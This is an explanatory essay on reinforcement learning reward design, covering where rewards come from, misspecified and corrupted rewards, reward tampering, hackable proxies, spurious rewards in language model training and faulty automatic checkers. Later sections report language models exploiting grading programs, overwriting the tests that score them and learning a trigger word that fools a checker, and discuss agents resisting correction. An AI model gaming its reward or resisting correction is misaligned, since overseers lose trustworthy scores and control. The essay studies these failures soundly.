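Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. Its straight-line distance from its setpoint is 5 units. A unit of water reduces the distance to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. A unit of food reduces it to √(4² + 2²), or about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53, so the animal should drink first. Once it lacks nothing, another unit of water takes it 1 unit away from the setpoint and earns −1.

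In a typical experiment, a thirsty monkey works only for water. Its reward then matches the volume of water it receives, so the equipment seems to supply the reward. Reward stops matching volume as the monkey's thirst disappears, but the researcher has usually ended the session by then. Setpoints explain how a reward can arise without anything outside the animal supplying it, although something still has to determine the setpoints. Evolution could have determined the setpoint for thirst. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also form new setpoints for things like financial stability and moral worth. If people can choose these setpoints, they partly choose their own rewards, which Sutton and Barto's rule excludes.

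For the mathematics, it often makes no difference who does the scoring. The function in the table is a product of two factors:

p(s′, r | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′)

The first factor describes what happens, and the second describes how that is scored. Their product, and therefore the best policy, is the same whether the second factor belongs to the environment or to the agent. This assumes that the scorer has the same information in both cases. If the robot scores itself using its own camera, it cannot deduct a point for upsetting someone behind it.

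The practical difference is who is responsible for the reward. Suppose the robot throws away a can that someone had kept for sentimental reasons. If the reward is a fact about the environment, nobody seems to have made a mistake. Daumé's description has a similar drawback, because saying that the robot does the scoring may suggest that the robot chose the standard. The philosopher Julia Haas, in a guide to reinforcement learning for philosophers of mind, finds external rewards unproblematic in machine learning because a researcher designs them to communicate what the agent should achieve. She thinks the question of where rewards come from becomes difficult only in animals. She is right about where artificial rewards come from, but a reward designed by a researcher can still be a bad one.

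### An environment inside the body

Barto and the computer scientist Satinder Singh divide the environment in two, as Barto explains in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012). The external environment is everything outside the animal or robot. The agent is only the part of the animal or robot that learns from rewards, and the internal environment is everything else inside it. The internal environment includes a critic, which turns states into reward signals. The agent's outputs are decisions, which the muscles may carry out as movements, or they can have purely internal effects, such as releasing a hormone.

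Barto also distinguishes a reward from a reward signal. In psychology, a reward is an object or event that an animal comes back for, such as food, while the signal is produced inside the animal by its brain's reward system. The trigger for the signal can be external, such as a pat on the head, or internal, such as recalling a memory. It can also be both, as when a thirsty animal drinks water.

For the robot, the office is the external environment. The battery gauge, the can counter and the program that computes the score are the internal environment, and the learning program is the agent. The office only changes state, the robot does its own scoring, and the learning program receives its reward from outside itself. Much of the disagreement between Daumé and the textbook disappears, because "agent" means the whole robot in one account and only the learning program in the other. Singh, Lewis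 and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call the usual diagram "seriously misleading" for anyone comparing it with an animal's reward system, but they say their refinement makes no material difference to the theory.

The split shows where the critic is but not why it gives the scores it does. Barto acknowledges that the theory takes the reward signal for granted, but he considers this an advantage because it has let researchers develop methods that work with any reward.

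### When the agent's reward should differ from the goal

A designer who builds the critic might be expected to make it compute the designer's own measure of success. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found that a different reward can produce more success by that measure. They define the best reward function as

r* = the r in 𝓡 that maximizes E[F(h)]

where 𝓡 is the set of reward functions the designer can choose from, and h is everything that happens while the agent learns with r in a randomly drawn environment. F, the fitness function, scores that whole life. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call the choice of r the "optimal reward problem".

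In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stopped its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The food and water stayed in place throughout a life, but their corners varied between lives, so the agent had to learn where they were.

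The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Rewarding fitness alone, with 1 for a step without hunger and 0 otherwise, worked very poorly. The best function gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry most of the time, so the important difference was the 0.04 between −0.05 and −0.01, which acted as a small penalty for being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-only function included such a penalty. Its size also mattered, because some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent kept drinking and did not eat often enough.

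A perfect planner would not need the penalty, because it would know that it has to drink before it can eat. A learner has to discover this by trial and error, and the penalty gives it an immediate reason to look for water. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this explanation on a simulated bird that searched three corridors for worms. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. If the bird could plan at least eight steps ahead, no reward worked better than a point for each worm. If it could plan only some of those steps, it ate more worms when it was also rewarded for actions it had not recently taken in the same place. In some cases, this extra reward helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

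In a second experiment, the bird could see a worm only when it was in the same cell. When its only reward was a point per worm, the bird ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate one every 167. The best reward gave a weight of 0.989 to actions the bird had not taken recently and 0.147 to eating, and with it the bird ate a worm about every 13 steps. A bird that could remember where it had looked, and plan accordingly, ate one about every 9 steps.

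This reward is an excellent training signal for this particular bird, but it is wrong as a statement of the designer's goal, because a bird that keeps trying neglected actions and never eats would score well. The reward hypothesis could therefore be true of the designer's measure of success even when the agent should receive a different signal. A better agent may also need a different reward. If the bird gained a memory, a reward that still gave more for novelty than for worms might hold it back.

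Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want the agent to achieve, not to use the reward to teach it how. The thirst penalty, which Barto helped find, breaks this rule. Both positions are defensible, because Singh and colleagues tested every reward function against a separate measure of success, whereas a designer who adds a bonus on a hunch has no such test. But the test requires that someone has already chosen the right measure, and it doesn't explain where that measure comes from.

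### Seven sources

In games, the rules supply the score, so a researcher does not have to decide what counts as winning. But a program needs rules that settle every position. The usual rule sets for Go agree about almost every game but differ in rare cases, so the programmers had to pick one that a computer could apply. Using the score as the reward also assumes that winning is all the designer wants. Someone who wants a chess partner for a child may prefer a program that sometimes loses.

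A sensor reading can also serve as the reward. In its course material, the Gureckis Lab suggests teaching a robot to keep its battery charged by giving the robot a reward "inversely proportional to the battery reading". Taken literally, this gives ten times as much reward at 10% charge as at full charge, so the robot would do best to keep its battery nearly flat. The lab presumably meant a penalty. Whoever designs such a reward assumes that the sensor measures the quantity accurately, that the quantity tracks the goal, and that the formula gives more reward for better readings.

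More often, designers write a formula that combines several measurements. Sutton and Barto suggest giving a robot arm 1 point for each object it places correctly and a small penalty at each step for jerky movement. Using such a formula assumes that the designer has thought of everything that matters and weighted it sensibly. Small errors can have large effects. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that if the rewards for winning and losing a board game are swapped, the same learning program becomes very good at losing.

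Human ratings can supply the reward without a formula, because people can often recognize good work they could not define. Sutton and Barto mention a simple version, in which a robot loses points when somebody yells at it. Using ratings assumes that the raters notice what matters, judge it by similar standards and have enough time. At 30 seconds each, a million ratings would take one person about four years of full-time work.

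Developers of language models often train a reward model on a limited number of human ratings and use it to score everything else. They assume that it will still predict people's judgments when the agent's behavior no longer resembles the rated examples. In a variant, a language model grades answers against written guidelines. This requires fewer human ratings, but developers must assume that the grader understands the guidelines the way the people who wrote them did.

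An automatic checker can supply rewards without a person judging each answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, learned by interacting with a formal proof system, according to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*. Such a system accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. This still assumes that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Software is usually checked with a set of tests, but a program can pass them and still fail on untested cases. Most things people want from a machine, such as a tactful letter, have no automatic checker.

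Evolution is the one source of reward without a designer. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) simulates agents that inherit their parents' reward functions with small mutations, learn to maximize them, and die of hunger or old age. Reward functions that keep agents alive and reproducing become more common, without the central procedure that selected the best ones in Singh and colleagues' experiment. Barto expects evolved rewards to reflect features of the world that stayed the same for many generations, such as the signs of good food. An evolved reward may therefore stop being useful when the world changes. A designer who copied this process would get agents that survive, which may not be what the designer wants.

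### Rewards from measured effects

Silver and Sutton's 2025 book chapter "Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that future agents will learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions rather than from human data. They want rewards to come from measured effects in the world instead of from people who judge an action before seeing its results. For example, a recipe's rating would come from someone who had eaten the dish rather than someone who had read the recipe and guessed how it would taste.

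Silver and Sutton list dozens of quantities that could serve as rewards, including profit, exam results, energy consumption, pain and "likes". They concede that an agent built to maximize only one of these would not do whatever its users asked, so they propose a neural network that selects and combines measurements according to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might compute a reward from the user's heart rate, hours of sleep and steps. For "help me learn Spanish", it might use exam results. Users would also say how satisfied they are, and their answers would correct the network over time. Byrnes quotes the plan at length in his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

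This plan has the same two levels as the optimal reward problem, with the user's satisfaction as the measure of success and the measurements as the agent's reward. Its main advantage is that it saves human effort. If a fitness tracker reports every minute and the user gives a rating once a week, the agent receives 10,080 readings for each rating. Measurements can also correct a rater's mistakes. For example, a student may rate lessons highly because they are enjoyable but still fail the exam. But the network that chooses the measurements is a reward model with more inputs. It depends on the user's ratings, so the plan still relies on the user noticing what matters, and it also requires someone to choose the exam.

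Byrnes objects that the plan does not identify a reward function that a powerful agent could safely maximize. An agent rewarded for the user's steps could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. Silver and Sutton could reply that a dissatisfied user would give a low rating and the network would learn to value something else. Byrnes agrees that such correction works well today, when developers can switch an agent off, change its reward and try again. He expects it to fail once agents plan well enough to treat the correction as an obstacle. He compares these agents to people addicted to opioids who take naltrexone, which in effect edits their own reward function to fit what they want.

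Byrnes also thinks today's chatbots make the problem look easier than it is. They learned how to behave by imitating human writing, and people are mostly kind because something in the brain's reward system makes kindness and following norms feel good in themselves. An agent that learned mainly from rewards would have neither source of kindness unless its reward function supplied one. Byrnes has spent years studying how the brain does this and says nobody yet knows.

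His forecast that such agents would be indifferent to whether people live or die is much harder to support than his objection to the plan. The forecast relies on an analogy with human brains and on the assumption that future agents will learn little from imitation, an assumption that many current systems contradict. Silver and Sutton also claimed less than he suggests, since they offered their plan as a sketch of one approach that might work. But his narrower point, that a list of measurable quantities is not yet a reward function, does not depend on the forecast.

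Byrnes says that a typical textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. Sutton and Barto's section on goals and rewards takes up about a page, although a later chapter returns to reward design. To show why the subject needs more attention, Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. They are the same penalty, because whatever computes the reward can deduct points only for the lies it detects, even though the first sounds sensible and the second dangerous.

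## What makes a reward correct, and how rewards go wrong

A reward is right or wrong only relative to somebody's goal. For example, a penalty for detected lies suits a designer who wants to test a lie detector, but not one who wants an honest assistant.

### Ranking policies as the designer would

A reward function is correct for a designer if ranking the policies open to the agent by expected return gives the same order as the designer's preferences, including ties. The same reward function can therefore be correct for a landlord who pays for the heating but incorrect for a tenant whose home is left cold.

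A weaker standard requires only that the best policy under the reward be the one the designer likes best. This is enough if the agent finds that policy and stays in the environment the designer chose the reward for. Suppose a family wants its living room at 21 °C and thinks a degree too warm is as bad as a degree too cold. The reward deducts 3 points for each degree below 21 °C but only 0.2 for each degree above. Holding the room at 21 °C is still the best policy, so the reward meets the weaker standard. Then a valve wears out, and the heating can produce only 20 °C or 30 °C. The controller chooses 30 °C, because it loses 1.8 points for being nine degrees too warm and would lose 3 for being one degree too cold. A controller with a working valve could make the same choice if it stopped learning too early.

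Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee good behavior, since an agent may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training, as the CoinRun agents did. When the reward is incorrect, good learning can itself cause bad behavior, because a better algorithm may find a loophole sooner. DeepMind (2020) attributes the exploitation of loopholes to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

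### A bad formula, a faulty sensor and a lamp

Suppose the family's house cools to 15 °C when the heating is off. Keeping it at 21 °C costs $0.40 an hour, and the family would pay $0.30 an hour to avoid each degree of discomfort. The intended hourly reward is therefore minus the cost of energy, minus $0.30 for each degree away from 21 °C while somebody is home. When somebody is home, the reward is −0.40 an hour if the house is kept at 21 °C and −1.80 if it is left at 15 °C.

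If the designer forgets to make the reward depend on somebody being at home, the controller heats an empty house all day. The reward is misspecified because its formula ranks a wasteful policy above a thrifty one, even though the thermometer is accurate and the program computes exactly what the designer wrote.

Now suppose the formula is right, but afternoon sun on the thermometer adds 6 degrees to its reading. With the heating off, the thermometer shows 21 °C when the room is at 15 °C, so the controller receives a reward of 0 instead of −1.80. It leaves the heating off even though the family is cold. This reward is corrupted because it differs from what the intended formula would give for the true temperature.

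On a cloudy day the thermometer works again, but the controller can also switch on a lamp beside it. The lamp adds 6 degrees to the reading and costs $0.01 an hour. With the lamp on and the heating off, the controller receives −0.01, which is better than the −0.40 for heating the room. The intended reward would be −1.81. This is reward tampering, because the controller's own action changes the process that produces its reward. The controller can discover the lamp's effect by trial and error, without understanding thermometers.

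Everitt and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the inputs of the reward function, as with the lamp, from tampering with the function itself, as a controller would if it changed its target from 21 °C to 15 °C. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) adds a type for learned reward models, in which the agent influences the people whose feedback trains the model. A controller could do this by displaying "21 °C" on the wall just before asking the family whether they were comfortable.

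The boundary between tampering and misspecification is blurry. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering if the state recorded its effects. If the state shows whether the lamp is on, the designer can add a penalty for using it, and leaving out that penalty looks like another mistake in the formula. The distinction still matters when choosing a fix, because changing the formula does not shield the thermometer from the lamp.

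### True and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put all of these faults into one model. They extend the Markov decision process with a second reward function, so that each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), which the designer cares about, and an observed reward R̂(s), which the agent receives. A corruption function C connects the two:

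R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. Where the sensor works, Cₛ leaves the true reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the observed reward there is 1 whatever the true reward is. In another, which really happened, an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race.

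Corruption is harder to deal with than random noise. If a thermometer reads too high as often as too low, the average of many readings is close to the truth. But the sensor in the shower always shows 1, so averaging more of its readings gets no closer to the true reward.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for its environment. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if the agent can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

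The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. In the mirror world, the true reward of each state is 1 − Ṙ(s), and the corruption function differs so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent receives the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so if it collects a total of G over t steps in the first world, it collects t − G in the mirror world.

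Let M be the highest total that any policy could achieve in the first world, and m the lowest. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − m, so the agent's regrets are

first world: M − G

mirror world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

These add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of M − m. The worst policy in the first world has regret M − m. Applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

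Suppose the household robot can spend each of 100 hours either in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or baking cakes, where it observes 0. In one possible world these readings are correct. In another, the true rewards are reversed, so an hour in the shower is worth 0 and an hour of baking is worth 1. A robot that spends 90 hours in the shower has a regret of 10 in the first world and 90 in the second. Dividing its time equally gives a regret of 50 in both, and no policy can guarantee less. More readings wouldn't help, because both worlds produce the same ones.

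Everitt and colleagues don't find this result surprising, because the theorem allows corruption that destroys any connection between true and observed rewards. The person who installed a thermometer usually knows that it doesn't show low temperatures as high ones. The theorem shows that this kind of knowledge must come from something other than the rewards.

Some knowledge about the environment is not enough to guarantee good performance. Everitt and colleagues also consider environments where at most two states are corrupt, the agent can go wherever it likes and most states have fairly high true rewards. In the worst of these environments, an ordinary agent can still lose an average of 1 − 1/n in reward per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, it loses 0.9 out of a possible 1. An agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximize the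 true reward does just as badly under almost any initial beliefs. This happens because the agent learns about a state's reward only when it is in that state, so it can't use readings from the kitchen to discover that a reward of 1 in the shower is false.

### Checking one state from another

The agent can escape this problem if it can learn about a state's reward from elsewhere. Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false readings. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also be 0 and 0 or 1 and 1, with one false reading. Suppose instead that the agent receives a report on both states in each state, and both reports give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. At least one report must be true, and the two agree, so both values are right.

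Everitt and colleagues generalize this to any number of states, of which at most q produce false reports. The agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward from a state known to be reliable or from more than 2q states (at least three when q = 1). In the second case, at most q reports are wrong and at least q + 1 are right, so a majority vote gives the true reward.

In the family's living room, two thermometers in the shade can be used to correct one in the sun, but comparing three on the same sunny wall won't reveal the error because all three share it. The theorem assumes a limit on the number of false sources, and the designer has to ensure that the sources don't share a fault. Everitt and colleagues think this assumption is plausible when errors come from the agent's sensors in a particular place. It is less suitable for a human supervisor who makes the same mistake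 about a state every time someone asks. Methods that infer the intended reward from people's choices or other evidence therefore need their own assumptions about how people err.

### When a proxy is safe to maximize

A designer who can't write down the true reward may use a proxy, a simpler reward that stands in for it. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. An agent that switched from one of these policies to the other would then score higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. An unhackable proxy can rate two policies as equal when one is truly better, but it never rates the worse one higher.

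In their example, a robot cleans some of the three rooms in a house, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, which is truly worth twice as much. Ignoring differences between rooms can also be harmful. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each still never ranks a worse set higher. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks cleaning it alone below cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth only 2.5 together.

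Even the safe proxies in this example stop being safe if the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1, the same as under the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, scores only 0.5 under the proxy but 1.5 under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the agent may choose actions at random, a proxy that never reverses the true reward's ranking of policies must be either a correct reward, which ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or useless, because it gives every policy the same value.

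The argument is simplest for an agent that can pick a policy at random at the start and then follow it throughout. Suppose the true reward and the proxy never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither gives all policies the same value. Then some policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both. The agent can mix these two by choosing the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture improves steadily by both rewards, so any other policy X is as good as some mixture by each reward. Suppose the matching λ is 0.6 by the true reward and 0.4 by the proxy. Then the mixture with λ = 0.5 is worse than X by the true reward but better by the proxy, which contradicts the assumption. The two λs must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two rewards give the same ranking. Skalse and colleagues need a different proof for agents that choose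 actions at random separately in each state, but reach the same conclusion.

The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum by one of the rewards, but not if we consider only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list whose policies don't all behave alike, there is a useful proxy that never reverses a preference and still differs from the true ranking.

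Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their test is very strict. It counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely the agent is to encounter it. For example, a robot that learns to wash dishes could in theory have solved climate change instead, which would score badly by a dishwashing reward and very well by human values, but that is no reason to distrust the dishwashing reward. The dangerous reversals are those that training is likely to reach. Skalse and colleagues describe how true and proxy rewards often rise together at first, which encourages the designer to trust the proxy, until the true reward suddenly falls. They also report that in 2022 Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a proxy as safe without limits on what the agent can do or on how far training goes, but it can't be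 used to predict how often a particular proxy will fail.

### A small error with a large effect

A reward that is nearly right can lead to the worst possible behavior. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state environment, which can represent a robot in a repair shop. While waiting, the robot earns 0 and has a 1% chance each hour of getting a customer. It then spends an hour preparing the job, for a reward of −1, and an hour completing it, for a reward of 100, before it goes back to waiting. It could also keep preparing indefinitely instead of completing the job.

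The robot waits an average of 100 hours for a customer, so a full cycle takes 102 hours and earns a reward of 99, or about 0.97 per hour. Preparing forever earns −1 per hour, the lowest possible rate.

Now suppose the designer gives 2 for an hour of preparation instead of −1, because preparation leads to finished jobs. A full cycle earns 102 in 102 hours, or 1 per hour, while preparing forever earns 2 per hour. Although success is worth 100, the 3-point error is enough to make the best policy one that never finishes a job, which was the worst policy when preparation earned −1.

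Marklund and colleagues describe the designer's mistake as mixing up reward and value. Preparation has a high value, since it makes a large reward likely, but it is unpleasant in itself. If V is the value of each state under the best policy, the mistaken reward has the form

(1 − β) × true reward + β × V

apart from its unit and zero point. They prove that however small a fixed share β is, the best policy under this reward becomes the worst one if success is valuable enough and customers are rare enough. Two features of the example matter. The agent can't reach the most rewarding state often, and it can stay as long as it likes in a state that is only a means to it. The theorem covers just this three-state process, although Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in larger environments with these features.

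Ng, Harada and Russell's bonuses would encourage preparation without this problem, because a robot gains nothing from them by staying in the same state.

Rewards learned from people's choices can contain the same mistake, because people judge a situation partly by where it leads. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. People compared short clips of play, and the researchers fitted a reward to these comparisons as though each one depended only on rewards within the clips. The agent trained on this reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

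### Rewards written by experts

The theory doesn't establish whether experienced designers make such mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2021) reviews the rewards in 19 publications on self-driving cars, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals. For ten of the publications, Knox and colleagues tried to work out the whole reward function, usually by corresponding at length with its designers. They applied eight simple checks and found several common patterns of faulty design.

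One of the checks is whether the reward unintentionally encourages bad behavior. Suppose a car earns 1 point for each meter it drives and loses 1,000 for a crash. A car that drives 3 kilometers and then crashes scores 2,000 points more than one that stays parked. Few designers would agree with that ranking, and they can work it out by hand before training anything. This makes the review's findings more telling, since both the designers and their papers' reviewers missed the faults. But the review covers only one field, and faults in a published reward don't show how a car trained on it would drive.

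Simple checks also have limits. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later survey of driving rewards, found no other comprehensive method for validating them. It describes looking for unintended incentives by hand as impractical in a domain as complex as driving, and calls for automatic validation, perhaps starting with programs that generate critical traffic scenarios.

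When a reward for success alone gives too little feedback, designers often look for a more helpful one by trying a reward, watching what the agent learns, and adjusting it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed through computational experiments that such a reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings. It may work well with the algorithm on which the designer tested it but badly with another. They found the same problem when they observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions.

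Singh and colleagues deliberately fitted rewards to a particular learner. This is more dangerous when a designer does it without noticing and later treats the reward as a description of the task.

Booth and colleagues also found that experts typically judged each state-action pair separately. But the agent maximizes total reward, and sensible scores for single steps can add up to a bad ranking of whole runs, as they did when the robot in the corridor earned a bonus for entering the room.

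### Better mathematics from random rewards

A model can also improve when it is trained with a plainly wrong reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. In the first version of the paper, they also reported a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers.

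The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If a coin toss decides the rewards, good and bad answers are equally likely to get above-average rewards, so the changes should cancel out.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a word's probability. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Allowing larger increases for words that are already likely may strengthen the model's existing habits. Qwen often worked through problems in code without running it, and the share of its answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. Other models, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing from such rewards.

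Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Its figure was zero on a set of problems published after its release. They then generated new arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that misleading rewards activate stored answers instead of reasoning.

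Part of the gain may also have come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the original model did much better on MATH-500 without the standard chat format, and that much of its apparent improvement came from adapting to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores in several papers of this kind, including that of Shao and colleagues, against official or standardized results and found discrepancies.

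Memorization can't explain all the gains from random rewards, however. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also found such gains in Llama models and another model family. Their analysis suggests that clipping makes a model's answers less varied but provides no useful signal about which answers are better. They propose instead that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce.

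Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that proposal on two versions of OLMo 2. Developers had saved one at the end of its main training on general text and the other soon after the start of a second stage with selected, higher-quality material. Both then learned from exactly the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each, so neither had fewer wrong answers to learn from. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the later version gained more on average:

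| Source of the answers | Mean gain, earlier version | Mean gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The difference must therefore lie partly in the model being trained. Mao and colleagues suggest that the later version already had abilities it did not fully use, and that random changes sometimes made them easier to use.

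Their most striking results need careful interpretation. With answers from the earlier version, one run raised the later version from 13.5% to 80%. That run accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point mean gain, since the other fifteen improved by only about 0.4 points on average. Picking the best of sixteen runs by test score also uses the right answers, even though the reward didn't.

A random reward gives every policy the same expected return, so it isn't correct for any goal that some policies achieve better than others. These studies show that a model's score can rise for reasons unrelated to what was rewarded. An improvement after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward was correct, unless the researchers also report how much the score improves with a random reward.

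### Faulty checkers

Most of these experiments used an automatic checker to supply the correct rewards, and checkers make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such mistakes. A checker can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. In one of the studies, the rates on MATH-500 were as follows:

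| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

The last column, J, is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which equals the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. For the language model, a right answer earns 0.838 on average and a wrong one 0.336, so J is about 0.50. If errors occur at random, theory predicts that a positive J slows learning without changing its direction, a J of 0 prevents learning, and a negative J makes the trained model worse.

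Tests of programs have the opposite weakness from fixed rules, because they can miss errors. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of software repair tasks graded by tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, for 28.5% of the tasks sampled in one audit, there was a repair that passed the tests despite being known to be wrong. In a separate study of 13 leading models on tasks with software tools, the share of runs that exploited the grading program ranged from 0 to 22.3%, depending on the model. These figures concern tests of finished models, where a fault makes the score misleading. A faulty reward during training can change what the model learns, but Gupta and Joshi found no study of how such faults affect training on long tasks of this kind.

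For shorter tasks, the evidence suggests that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the mathematics questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained without reward errors. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30% of the rewards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common mistakes. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong, while Llama got worse once 50% were wrong and learned the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones.

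Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues, who trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a certain word. The model learned to include the word, and by the end only 0.6% of its answers were correct, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the checker accepted the word only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Using a trusted checker at every second step kept accuracy from collapsing, but the model still produced the word.

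This agrees with the theory of corrupted rewards, in which two bad states can be enough to ruin an agent's performance. It also shows why a checker's low error rate is not reassuring by itself. An answer that exploits the checker's error may almost never appear before training and then appear constantly, because each false reward makes it more common.

Whether a model finds the exploit depends on what it can already do. Gupta and Joshi also report that Khalifa and colleagues trained models in a setting where they could tamper with their reward by overwriting the tests that scored them. Only two of eight models learned to tamper from rewards alone. The researchers then trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained tampering, before reinforcement learning. Two of the six began to tamper within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Removing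 the examples that succeeded only according to the faulty score prevented this.

A checker can also become less accurate as the model improves, because the model's wrong answers become harder to recognize. In one study, a checker without access to the right answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Neither model was learning from the checker, so the result may not carry over to training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the model's own answers at the beginning and end of training, and having adversaries look for answers that fool it.

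## Learning when the given reward may be wrong

Designers usually test a reward before relying on it, and they keep it because the agent behaved well. An agent can use this fact if it treats the reward as evidence about the goal rather than as the goal's definition. It can then work out where that evidence is strong and where there is none.

### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behavior in the environments they have in mind. The agent reasons backward from the designer's choice to the true rewards that would explain it. If w̃ is the proxy the designer wrote, w a candidate for the true reward and M̃ the training environment, then

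P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[return under w when the agent follows w̃ in M̃])

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β describes the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer chooses blindly, and at a high β the designer nearly always picks the best proxy available. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M̃) × P(w)

where P(w) is its probability before the agent saw the proxy.

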